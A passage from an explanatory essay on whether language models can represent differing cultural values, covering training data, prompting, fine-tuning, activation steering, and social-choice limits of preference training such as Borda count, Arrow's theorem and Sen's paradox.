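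The model settles at 22% agreement because pretraining reduces its average penalty. With the 20:80 mix, agreeing 22% of the time gives a penalty of 0.53, the lowest possible without knowing the country. A model that always matched A's rate of agreement would average 1.02, so training would push it away from A's view. If each text were labelled with its country, the penalty could fall to 0.38, which no amount of unlabelled text could achieve.

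Balancing the data may not change what a user sees. Many assistants give their most likely answer most of the time, and that answer is "disagree" whether the probability of "agree" is 22% or 40%. Country A would need more than two-thirds of the weight before "agree" became more likely, and then users in country B would get an answer that 90% of people there reject.

Someone also has to choose the weights. Liu and colleagues consider it impossible to match all countries at once and suggest average human opinion as the ideal. But if A has five times as many people as B, counting every person equally gives 60% agreement, while counting every country equally gives 40%. A developer could instead count only the people who use the product. The surveys provide the 70% and 10% figures, but no basis for deciding which average is right. Post-training can move the default answer away from the mixture,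 but then the raters and the people who write the rules determine what it becomes.

### What better data could contain

The formula suggests that telling the model where a text belongs would help. In one experiment, Sahu and colleagues further trained a small multilingual model on only the cultural part of a dataset. Its score on NormAd, a test of etiquette in different countries, rose by just 0.2 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5. In another experiment, they kept the whole dataset but added labels for place, language, subject and type of cultural content. Compared with the same training without labels, the NormAd score rose by 8 points and the mathematics score didn't change, though the score on a test of everyday cultural facts fell slightly. Because the labels covered more than place, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of place, but the gain came without any new text.

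Developers can also collect ratings from more people. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied ratings of whether content is safe and found that raters' cultural regions explained some of the differences between their ratings, even after controlling for ordinary demographics. They estimate that raters from too few cultures would wrongly pass about 10% of the items as safe. Current models couldn't reliably replace the missing raters, but they could help identify the items where those raters are most needed.

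*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to turn people's opinions into training data. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the WVS with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers kept the questions about what people ought to do and sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, in proportion to sex, age and education. For each respondent, a language model read a group of related answers and wrote everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the respondent's values and one plausible reply that doesn't. The dataset contains about 500,000 of these comparisons.

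The researchers then trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries. They scored the versions on the cultural dimensions of GLOBE, the survey of managers from which CCD-Bench takes its regions. Training reduced the model's distance from the country's own profile by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three in between. When people in India, Brazil and Japan compared replies without knowing which model wrote them, they judged the adapted model's reply more typical of their country 66% of the time. The adapted model's advantage was clear in India and Japan but not in Brazil. The evaluators saw only prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so the advantage is probably smaller in ordinary use.

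However, the adapted models stayed much more alike than the countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. A different training method kept 30%, so this loss looks like a technical problem that better methods may reduce. The models' scores on gender equality also barely moved, and it is harder to tell whether that problem is technical. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that existing safety training limits the change. To match some countries more closely, a model would have to endorse the view that men have a greater right to jobs than women. The dataset contains replies that do so, because some respondents hold that view, and the researchers leave it to others to decide whether a model should learn from them. If they are right about the cause, the obstacle is a conflict between two ideas of good behaviour rather than a lack of data.

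Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected judgments from people instead of having a model write them. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 6,000 questions answered by more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose situations they considered realistic and revealing of their culture, ranked the values at stake, and wrote the answer they thought right, along with answers to avoid. They did this once from their own view and once according to what they believed their community expects.

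On a standard values questionnaire, differences within a culture were nearly as large as those between cultures. The average gap between groups such as the young and the old in one culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. When language models played members of these communities, their answers varied less than real people's do. Their answers also tended to be closer to what people think their community expects than to what people themselves value. A developer who fills gaps in the data with simulated Koreans therefore risks teaching a model the most visible Korean norms and leaving out the views of Koreans who reject them. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) found a related fault across ten countries, where models often either missed an existing consensus or greatly exaggerated it.

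Re3Culture also found that a person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People put conformity above self-direction in questions of law and justice, but did the reverse in choices about their own lives. These findings raise doubts about deriving dilemmas from survey answers, as *PLURAL* does. They and *PLURAL*'s results can both hold, though, because a survey may capture what is typical of Indians in general but predict little about how one Indian would respond to a particular job offer.

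People's reasons matter as well as their votes. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first was concerned with accuracy and the second with public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true report that caused a panic, and a dataset that recorded only their votes would not show this. Ratings of model answers have the same weakness. Yao and colleagues examined PRISM, an older collection of such ratings. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of people's explanations for their choice mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A reward model that learns from these ratings may learn very little about values, however many ratings it gets.

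Better data of this kind would correct stereotypes and help a model represent dissenters within each country. It could also reveal disagreements that depend on facts, such as whether blasphemy laws prevent riots. But a fuller record of what Egyptians think, including their reasons and disagreements, would make p(y|x, c) more accurate without determining which c to use.

### Could a model infer the context?

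Requests almost always contain clues about where the user is. People mention prices in rupees, spell "colour" with a u, or ask about a school that exists in only one city. A sufficiently capable model might combine these clues to infer the user's location, and so never need to rely on a mixture of cultural values.

Suppose a request in the example contains a phrase that is nine times as common in texts from A as in texts from B. The weights on A and B then change from 20% and 80% to 69% and 31%, and the model agrees 52% of the time instead of 22%. A few more such clues would bring it close to A's 70%. Larger models are likely to get better at this, and some already adjust their answers about China according to the country where a company is said to operate. The objection is right to this extent, because guessing the context is a technical problem.

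Language alone, however, is a poor clue to a user's culture. Among the Arabic texts with cultural content that Sahu and colleagues could link to a country, 19% concerned Egypt, 11% Saudi Arabia and 6% Morocco, so a question in Arabic still gets an answer drawn from a mixture of cultures. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that a model's moral judgments vary with the language but don't preserve the differences between countries. Language may become an even weaker clue as models improve. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites evidence that larger, newer models answer ethical dilemmas more consistently across languages, and argues that this consistency implies a persistent Western lean.

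Now suppose the model correctly infers that the user lives in A. The user may still be one of the 30% there who disagree. With further clues from the user's age, religion or earlier conversations, the model could eventually predict what this particular person thinks about male leaders. If it then gave that answer, it would tell every user what they already believed. Some people might want that from an assistant and others would consider it flattery, and predicting users' opinions more accurately can't settle which of them is right.

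The user's country may not be the relevant one either. A woman in B might ask for help with a letter to her grandparents in A, or a firm with offices in both might want one promotion policy. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), a position paper, argues that AI systems should make such differences explicit and help people negotiate them, and that this remains useful even when the system knows a user's background. That would help the woman decide how much to concede to her grandparents in the letter. But the firm would still need one policy for its staff in A and B, and it couldn't decide which to adopt from an accurate account of both countries alone.

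A father in country A may begin to doubt his neighbours' views on women in politics, and so ask a model whether his daughter should stand for parliament. Even if the model correctly inferred his country, his age and his neighbours' views, its developer would still have to decide whether those views should affect its advice.

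## Can prompting, fine-tuning or steering make one model serve many cultures?

A user or developer can set the cultural point of view a model takes, so the model doesn't have to guess the user's culture. They can do this in the prompt, by training the model further, or by changing its internal calculations while it answers. Researchers mostly judge these methods by how closely the model's answers then match a population's views, but the person asking may not share those views. For example, a woman in Egypt who asks a model whether she should stand for parliament may reject the majority opinion there that men make better political leaders.

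### Naming a country in the prompt

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three ways of mentioning a country. A prompt could state "I am from Egypt", tell the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or ask how someone from Egypt would answer. In a fourth condition, the prompt used the local language but named no country. The researchers put 101 WVS questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. They measured the benefit of each prompt as

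gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer in English with no country named, R is its answer to the new prompt, and H is the set of answers people gave. For questions with ordered options, d is the Wasserstein distance. A positive gain means the prompt moved the model's answer closer to people's answers.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from… | How would someone from… answer? |
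|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which the wording hardly mattered. It cut GPT-5.4's gap by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's gap shrank slightly more, but Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting prompts. Every prompt ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option closest to "your view". That instruction fits badly with a forecast, so the test may understate how much forecasting helps.

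No prompt could have brought the gap to zero, because each model answered each question only once per prompt, while real populations are divided. In Egypt, the single answer closest to public opinion on male leaders is "agree", which is still 0.22 away by the formula used earlier. So part of the remaining gap comes from the test. To get the smallest possible gap, even a model with perfect knowledge of Egypt would have to answer "agree", which the woman rejects.

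The gains were largest for countries far from the models' defaults, including Jordan, Egypt and India. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the forecasting prompt also changed many answers, but GPT-5.4 came only slightly closer to public opinion and Qwen moved further away. Models improved most on religion and did fairly well on gender roles, but did poorly on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Naming a country seems to make a model draw on rough knowledge of it, which helps with large, well-known contrasts and much less with subtle ones.

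Building a model for a region didn't solve this. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked the Arabic-focused model Jais for forecasts about the three Arab countries, its answers moved away from public opinion by 0.022, while those of the four general models moved toward it by 0.036 to 0.121.

### Asking in the local language

The country prompts in that test were also in the local language, so the test can't separate the effect of naming a country from the effect of the language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) separates them, using ten models, 11 languages and 63 questions from the WVS and another survey of values. Telling a model to answer from a country's perspective improved the match more than asking in that country's language did. Doing both was no better than naming the country in an English prompt. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany,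 the United States and Japan.

Models sometimes responded to a country's name with a caricature. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. When answering as a Russian, Llama began several answers with "Comrade". A survey score would not detect these insulting caricatures, because it counts only which option the model picks.

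### Knowing a custom and acting on it

People who ask a model for advice need it to do more than pick the right option on a questionnaire. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn profiles of 75 countries into 9,261 everyday situations. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the custom is to open it later. Three downloadable models either chose between two courses of action or gave advice in their own words. Two other models judged whether the advice fitted the documented custom, and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

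When the prompt named only the country, the models chose the right option in 76% to 87% of situations but gave fitting advice in only 58% to 75%. Multiple-choice tests, which make up most of the evidence on culture, therefore make the models look better than they are.

Overall, naming both the country and the value behind a custom in the prompt raised the share of fitting advice by 8 to 13 percentage points over naming the country alone. Naming the value alone worked no better than naming the country alone. In one situation, a colleague in Thailand has a project plan with several errors. The relevant value is avoiding harm or offence to others, and the fitting advice is to point out the errors indirectly.

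The models were also easy to mislead. When the prompt named the country but described the opposite of its custom, the share of fitting advice fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than when the prompt gave no cultural information. The share fell to 8% or less when the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, and rose to between 43% and 91% when the user expressed doubt about the custom. Assistants that look things up may therefore follow a mistaken travel guide even when they would have given fitting advice without it.

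### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. A cheap way to do it is to freeze the model's original parameters W and add the product of two small matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + s·BA

Only A and B change during training, and s is a fixed number that scales their effect. The addition, called an adapter, can be ready within minutes.

Czolgowski and Iyasele used an adapter to correct Bielik, a Polish model. They chose the five groups it matched worst, all American, such as men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They trained the adapter on each group's most common answers to World Values Survey questions unrelated to religion, then asked Bielik how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its error for the five groups fell by 16.8%, so some of what it learned carried over to a new subject.

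But its error for Chinese groups rose by 50.2% on average. Its five worst-matched groups were all American before the training and all Chinese, mostly over 65, afterwards. This is probably because Bielik had learned to give higher numbers for everybody. Higher numbers matched Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious, but not the Chinese respondents, 52% of whom chose 1. The average change across all the groups left out of the training was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the larger errors for Chinese groups. The same method made the Chinese model Qwen3-4B worse for four of its five target groups. The study tested only one question, so the percentages may not apply to other subjects.

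Fine-tuning a model for one country doesn't have to worsen its results for another. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained one adapter on questions about values from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, with prompts that indicated the setting. It agreed with local judgements on 78.5% of the Chinese questions, 71.5% of the Indonesian ones and 91.6% of the Sri Lankan ones. Before further improvements, a shared adapter scored 87.3% on the Sri Lankan questions, compared with 83.4% for a separate one. A model can evidently learn different corrections for different countries if its training includes all of those countries. Bielik's training included only Americans, so the harm to its Chinese results looks like a technical fault.

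### Closer to the average, further from people

A more stubborn problem appeared when Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on the WVS answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. The models then played other respondents, described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. The researchers scored the similarity S of two answers from 0 to 100 and calculated

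alignment = average of S(model as person i, real person i)

diversity = average of 100 − S(model as person i, model as person j)

where i and j come from different countries. Fine-tuning raised the alignment of every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. It also reduced diversity from between 17.5 and 31.2 to between 0.5 and 10.6. The figure for real people is 37.9.

This measure compares people in different countries, so it doesn't directly show how much diversity disappeared within each one. But the number of different answers per question strongly suggests that much of it did. Real people gave 3.6 on average, while the fine-tuned models gave between 1.1 and 1.7. A model that gives almost everyone the same answer can't represent disagreement among Nigerians or between Nigerians and Americans.

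A model can match people's answers more often by ignoring their differences. Suppose that 60% of a group say yes to a question and 40% say no, and that you can't tell from their descriptions who gave which answer. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of them will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers yes will be right 60% of the time but never give the minority's answer. Any training that rewards matching individuals one by one therefore pushes the model toward always giving the majority's answer.

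Sometimes the fine-tuned models didn't even give the majority's answer. About 54% of people said they somewhat trust people of other nationalities, but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Only a minority of people gave that answer, though it is next to the most common one on the scale.

The models' match worsened more for some groups than for others. Zhang and colleagues tracked the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, three models matched it less well, and the other three matched it better or about as well as the overall trend would suggest. When the researchers excluded the United States and Australia from the training, all six models matched the group less well, by up to 24%. Removing Western data is therefore not enough to protect people whom a model already represents poorly.

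Part of the flattening may come from how the researchers collected the answers. They always took a model's most likely answer, so a model that had learned the 60:40 split perfectly would still have produced "yes" every time. They tested the original models the same way, so the loss is real, but sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities might recover some of the variety.

Training data can also preserve disagreement. Five people had answered each of the Indonesian questions that Kotalawala and Jayatilleke used. Training on the majority's answer gave an accuracy of 65.1%, while keeping the minority's votes by making every vote its own training example raised it to 68.9%. The finished system still returns one answer per question, so someone in the minority would not see her view in its output.

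### Combining community models

Developers can train a separate model or adapter for each community instead of using one set of parameters for every group. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, which has 11 adapters with different political, geographic, gender or age slants and lets the user choose among them. In Modular Pluralism, a general model draws on the output of several smaller community models. In principle this protects minorities, since Egyptian feminists could have their own model instead of having their views averaged with those of other groups.

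In practice, the extra models don't always help. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used three general models to predict the most common survey answers of 22 American groups, defined by traits such as religion, income and party. Modular Pluralism was right 39% to 48% of the time, depending on the general model. Naming the group in the prompt was right 51% to 57% of the time, and adding a profile of the group's values raised this to between 56% and 59%. This is one test of one design, and better community models might reverse the result. Somebody would still have to decide which communities get a model, and which one to use for someone who belongs to several.

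### Setting the strength of a value

VALUEFLOW is mainly meant to let people specify values directly. A prompt names a value, such as benevolence or security, and one of four strengths from "strongly rejects" (−2) to "strongly values" (+2). A method works if the reply expresses the value at about the requested strength.

Measuring that strength is difficult, because models disagree when they rate a text directly. Different models gave the same text ratings on opposite sides of zero in 48% of cases. Kim and colleagues therefore have a judge model rank each reply among texts whose scores they have already estimated. A formula called the Plackett–Luce model converts the rankings into a score. For two texts, it gives the probability that the judge will rank text i above text j as

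P(i above j) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

where θ is how strongly a text expresses the value. The final scores run from −10 to 10. Ranking reduced the rate of opposite signs to 29%, which is better but still high.

The ten models differed greatly in how much a prompt could change the values they expressed. Prompts could greatly increase or decrease how strongly Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 expressed a value. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changed little, especially when told to reject benevolence or universalism (which includes equality and tolerance). Across models, prompts hardly changed conformity, and models readily expressed more hedonism but not less.

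Combinations of values were harder to control. When a prompt set five values at once, the one with the strongest positive setting dominated the reply. A prompt that set conformity slightly positive could reduce it in the reply if it also set universalism strongly positive. The woman in Egypt may want this mixture, with a firm commitment to equality and some regard for what her family expects, but she might get advice that leaves her family out.

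### Changing what happens inside the model

Models represent text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. To steer a model using activations, researchers typically calculate the average difference between those for texts that express a value and those for texts that reject it. They then add a multiple of that difference to the model's activations as it writes. In principle, changing the multiple adjusts how strongly the model expresses the value, without retraining. Kim and colleagues found that such methods gave only limited control.

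Activations have been more useful for diagnosis. Arif and colleagues measured how much activations changed when a prompt named each of the 75 countries. In all three models, naming the United States changed them least, which suggests that the models already defaulted to an American setting. The models' advice showed the same default. When the prompt gave no cultural information, the advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

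To find out why a false statement about a custom misleads a model, they blocked Llama's and Gemma's access to the statement while the models were answering. The share of appropriate advice rose from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma, about as high as when the prompt contained no false statement. So the models already contained the correct information about the custom, and the false statement had overridden it.

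After training on correct advice for each country, the models gave better advice when the prompt named only the country, but they followed false statements even more often. When the training also included examples that corrected a false statement, the models gave fitting advice in 85% to 92% of such cases, and the method worked about as well for countries left out of the training. However, the models then followed true statements about customs 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before any training.

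This could harm dissenters. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false claims may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. If the woman writes that women in her family have always run for office, such a model might tell her that Egyptians don't behave this way.

### Concepts with no faithful counterpart

Most steering instructions name a value or a custom, usually in English, and some concepts may not translate fully. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, cite the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*. A translator might write "good job" or "you worked hard", but the phrase also conveys the speakers' relative status and a sense of indebtedness, which vary with the situation. Honorifics are similarly hard to translate into languages that lack them. Meanings also change over time. The Mandarin word *qíng* mostly meant "circumstance" in classical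 texts and now means "feeling".

Hsieh and Lian picture a concept as a cloud of points, one for each time someone uses it, with similar uses close together. A good translation should map the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other and preserve which uses lie near each other. They argue that for some concepts no mapping can do both. For example, "good job" may be the right translation on average but lose the distinctions that a Mandarin speaker cares about.

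The evidence for this is indirect. Hsieh and Lian's main experiment concerns Yami, the language of a people of about 5,000 on an island off Taiwan. In all nine models they examined, the activations for Yami most resembled those for related languages, though this pattern closely followed how little text each language has. Fine-tuning the neurons that seemed specific to particular languages improved translation no more than fine-tuning randomly chosen ones. Hsieh and Lian say their evidence doesn't settle whether more data would help.

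Even if they are right, a model can explain *xīnkǔ le* in a paragraph. The lack of a counterpart is a bigger obstacle to steering than to description, because a user who wants a model to "strongly value" something needs a name for it that the model understands as the user does.

### A woman who disagrees with her country

These methods are already useful for describing a culture, and they will probably improve. The woman can use a forecasting prompt to learn how most Egyptians would see her candidacy. The answer would be more useful to her if it also included the minority who share her view.

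The best approach to steerability is to let her state her own values and mention where she lives. This combination worked well in Arif and colleagues' test, and it lets the model consider how her neighbours may react without adopting their opinion. Adding her age, sex and education would help less. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research in which such traits explained under 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

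However, she may not choose the viewpoint herself. A company could put "answer as an Egyptian would" in standing instructions she never sees. Or she might mention Egypt only to ask about the deadline for candidates, and get more discouraging advice as a result. Wedgwood and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether "I am from Egypt" should change a model's answers. More accurate steering can't settle that question, because it makes the model better at following whichever instruction it receives.

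A developer could fine-tune the default answer toward each country's majority view, perhaps in national versions of the product, but the model would then tell her that men make better leaders. A default that favours equality would suit her but contradict the views of most other Egyptians who ask. The studies can't show which answer is right, because they count a model as improved when its answers move closer to those of the surveyed population, whatever that population believes.

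Developers must also decide what a model should refuse to express. Suppose the woman's brother wants a speech to persuade the family that she shouldn't stand for election because politics is for men. A fully steerable model would write both his speech and hers. A model that is hard to steer against equality might weaken his or decline to write it. VALUEFLOW's measure would count this as poor steerability, and the brother would agree, but his sister might call it a safeguard. Better engineering would let the developer carry out either policy more reliably, but the developer would still have to choose between them.

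## Can one training rule combine conflicting preferences fairly?

A developer who doesn't want to decide alone how a model should answer can ask many people to compare answers, then train the model on their choices. This is the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. It reduces many people's opinions to a single set of scores, so it works as an election, though nobody designed it as one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training formula a "hidden ballot box". Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions from their members' preferences, can identify which voting rule the formula implements and what limits apply to any replacement.

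### From comparisons to a trained model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual steps. Once raters have compared pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a wider gap predicts a more one-sided vote. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which for each comparison is

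log(1 + exp(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]))

The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly without moving too far from the reference model, the version it started from. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The training maximises

average of r(y) − β · D(π‖π_ref)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible solution is

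π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, that insulting a prophet should not be a crime, and 30% prefer answer B, that it should. The penalty is smallest when the predicted vote split matches the actual split, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, β = 1 produces a model that gives A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the gap counts ten times as much, and the model gives A about 99.98% of the time. At the same β, even if the reference model gave B 90% of the time, the trained model would give A 99.8% of the time.

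The Bradley–Terry model treats the majority view as the correct answer and the 30% who chose B as noise. This makes sense if all the raters are trying to judge the same thing, such as which summary is more accurate, and some of them make mistakes, but the raters who chose B didn't make a mistake. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers go further and keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which removes any record of disagreement from the reward model's training data.

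The 70% is also a share of the raters, who may differ from the users. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Hiring a more representative group would fix that mismatch, but β, which looks like a technical setting, would still determine how often the model gives the minority's answer.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

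With more than two answers, the size of the majority doesn't alone determine the result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when ratings depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, the model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

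The proof is short if the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give any answer any score. The penalty reaches its minimum only when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its real average win rate. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their real win rates.

In an invented example, three groups of raters judge three replies to the question about insulting a prophet: "yes", "no" and a balanced reply that sets out both positions.

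| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | No | Balanced | Yes |
| 14% | Balanced | Yes | No |
| 30% | Yes | Balanced | No |

"No" wins 56% of its comparisons with each of the other replies. The balanced reply wins 44% against "no" and 70% against "yes". Its average of 57% gives it the highest reward, although most raters prefer "no". Halpern and colleagues describe this as the classic complaint about Borda, that it can favour bland options over ones that people love or hate. This bias may be one reason assistants often answer disputed questions by listing both sides.

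The balanced reply can lose its lead without any rater changing their mind. If the developer adds a paraphrase of it to the list, raters split evenly when comparing the two versions. The balanced reply's average then falls to 55%, and "no" wins. Such near-copies are common because a language model usually writes the candidate answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It works, but someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

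Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. The first group makes up 56% of raters. If members amounting to 10% of all raters falsely claimed to prefer "yes" to the balanced reply, the balanced reply's average would fall to 52% and the group's favourite would win.

The reward model can even rank one answer below another when every rater prefers the first. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that this can happen if the score must be a weighted sum of an answer's features. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights, and sometimes the best overall fit gets a unanimous comparison wrong. This fault is purely technical, since no rater wanted the result.

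### How strongly people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students about college. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Preference training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from each mention and the other 20% gain 10. Users then gain an average of 1.2 units from each mention, but would vote against it four to one.

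Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad such losses can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and define distortion as the worst-case value of

best achievable average utility / trained model's average utility

A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that a rater with utilities u(a) and u(b) prefers a with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−η[u(a) − u(b)])), where η measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the β above.) If each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

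(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many possible answers. For η = 5, this is 2.53.

For example, suppose 20% of people value one answer, M, at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value M at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With η = 5, M wins almost exactly half its comparisons against any other answer, because the minority nearly always chooses M and the majority only slightly prefers the alternative. A developer who looks at the votes sees a tie between all the answers, and more raters would only confirm it. But M has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others only 0.08, so a developer who picks at random from a long list will probably choose an answer with only 40% of M's average utility.

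Standard preference training can do worse than this limit. If the developer lets the model move as far as it likes from the reference model, the distortion is above the limit but at most the limit's square, which is 6.42 for η = 5. If the developer restricts that movement, as is usual, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues found that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit exactly. Instead of using a reward model, it searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. These results are all for worst cases that the researchers constructed, so they don't measure how much welfare people lose with real assistants.

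Much of this problem is technical, because better questions would reveal how much people care. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the kinds of preferences people hold and how common each is. The time a rater takes to choose also helps show how strongly they feel.

Even once developers know how strong each person's preferences are, they still have to compare them across people. A believer may find a limerick about the Prophet deeply hurtful, and a satirist may find a ban on it intolerable, but no survey has a common unit for measuring both. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

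### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any voting rule could avoid faults like Borda's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions that Arrow thought a rule should meet:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a collective ranking, which may have ties but never goes in a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
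- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are three or more options. To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose three cultures of equal size are choosing how a model should respond when someone asks whether a blasphemy law is just. The model could judge by the majority's values in the user's country, judge by human rights law, or decline.

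| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture 1 | Local values | Human rights | Decline |
| Culture 2 | Human rights | Decline | Local values |
| Culture 3 | Decline | Local values | Human rights |

Each ranking makes sense. For example, people in the third culture may think that only scholars should judge religious law, but prefer local values to a foreign treaty if the model must answer. But two of the three cultures prefer local values to human rights, two prefer human rights to declining, and two prefer declining to local values. Whichever policy the developer picks, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

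A reward model can't represent this circle, because its scores are numbers and numbers have an order. It gives all three policies the same score, so the reference model determines the choice. Borda count meets Arrow's other conditions but breaks the fourth. In the earlier example, suppose the 14% who ranked "yes" above "no" swap the two. "No" then rises to 63% and overtakes the balanced reply, although nobody has changed how they rank "no" against the balanced reply.

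Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen that universal alignment through democratic preference training is impossible. That is true if "democratic" means meeting every condition, but developers can give up the least important one. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that voters' preferences will often form a cycle. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets all five conditions. It also assumes that the rule uses only rankings and produces one ranking for everybody, so it doesn't cover rules that use strength of preference or models that give different users different answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a similar theorem for rules that choose a single winner, so giving up the full ranking doesn't avoid the problem.

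Nash learning does without a collective ranking. In the three-culture example, it would use each policy a third of the time. When one answer beats every other in a direct vote, it always gives that answer. It would therefore always give A in the 70:30 example, so it serves the minority no better than ordinary preference training with a low β.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that letting people decide private matters for themselves, rather than by vote, can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences.

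Suppose a model can write one copy of a satirical text about a religion. Either a believer reads it, or a critic of the religion does, or nobody does. The believer would like nobody to read it, but would rather suffer through it than let the critic enjoy it. The critic most wants the believer to read it, and would rather read it than see it go to waste. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes as follows:

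believer's ranking: nobody, believer, critic

critic's ranking: believer, critic, nobody

Two principles together rule out every outcome. The first is that people decide for themselves what they read. "Critic" and "nobody" differ only in whether the critic reads the text, so the critic's preference rules out "nobody". "Believer" and "nobody" differ only in whether the believer reads it, and the believer prefers not to, so "believer" is ruled out too. The second principle is that a rule shouldn't choose an outcome if everyone prefers another one. Both people prefer "believer" to "critic", which rules out "critic", the only remaining outcome.

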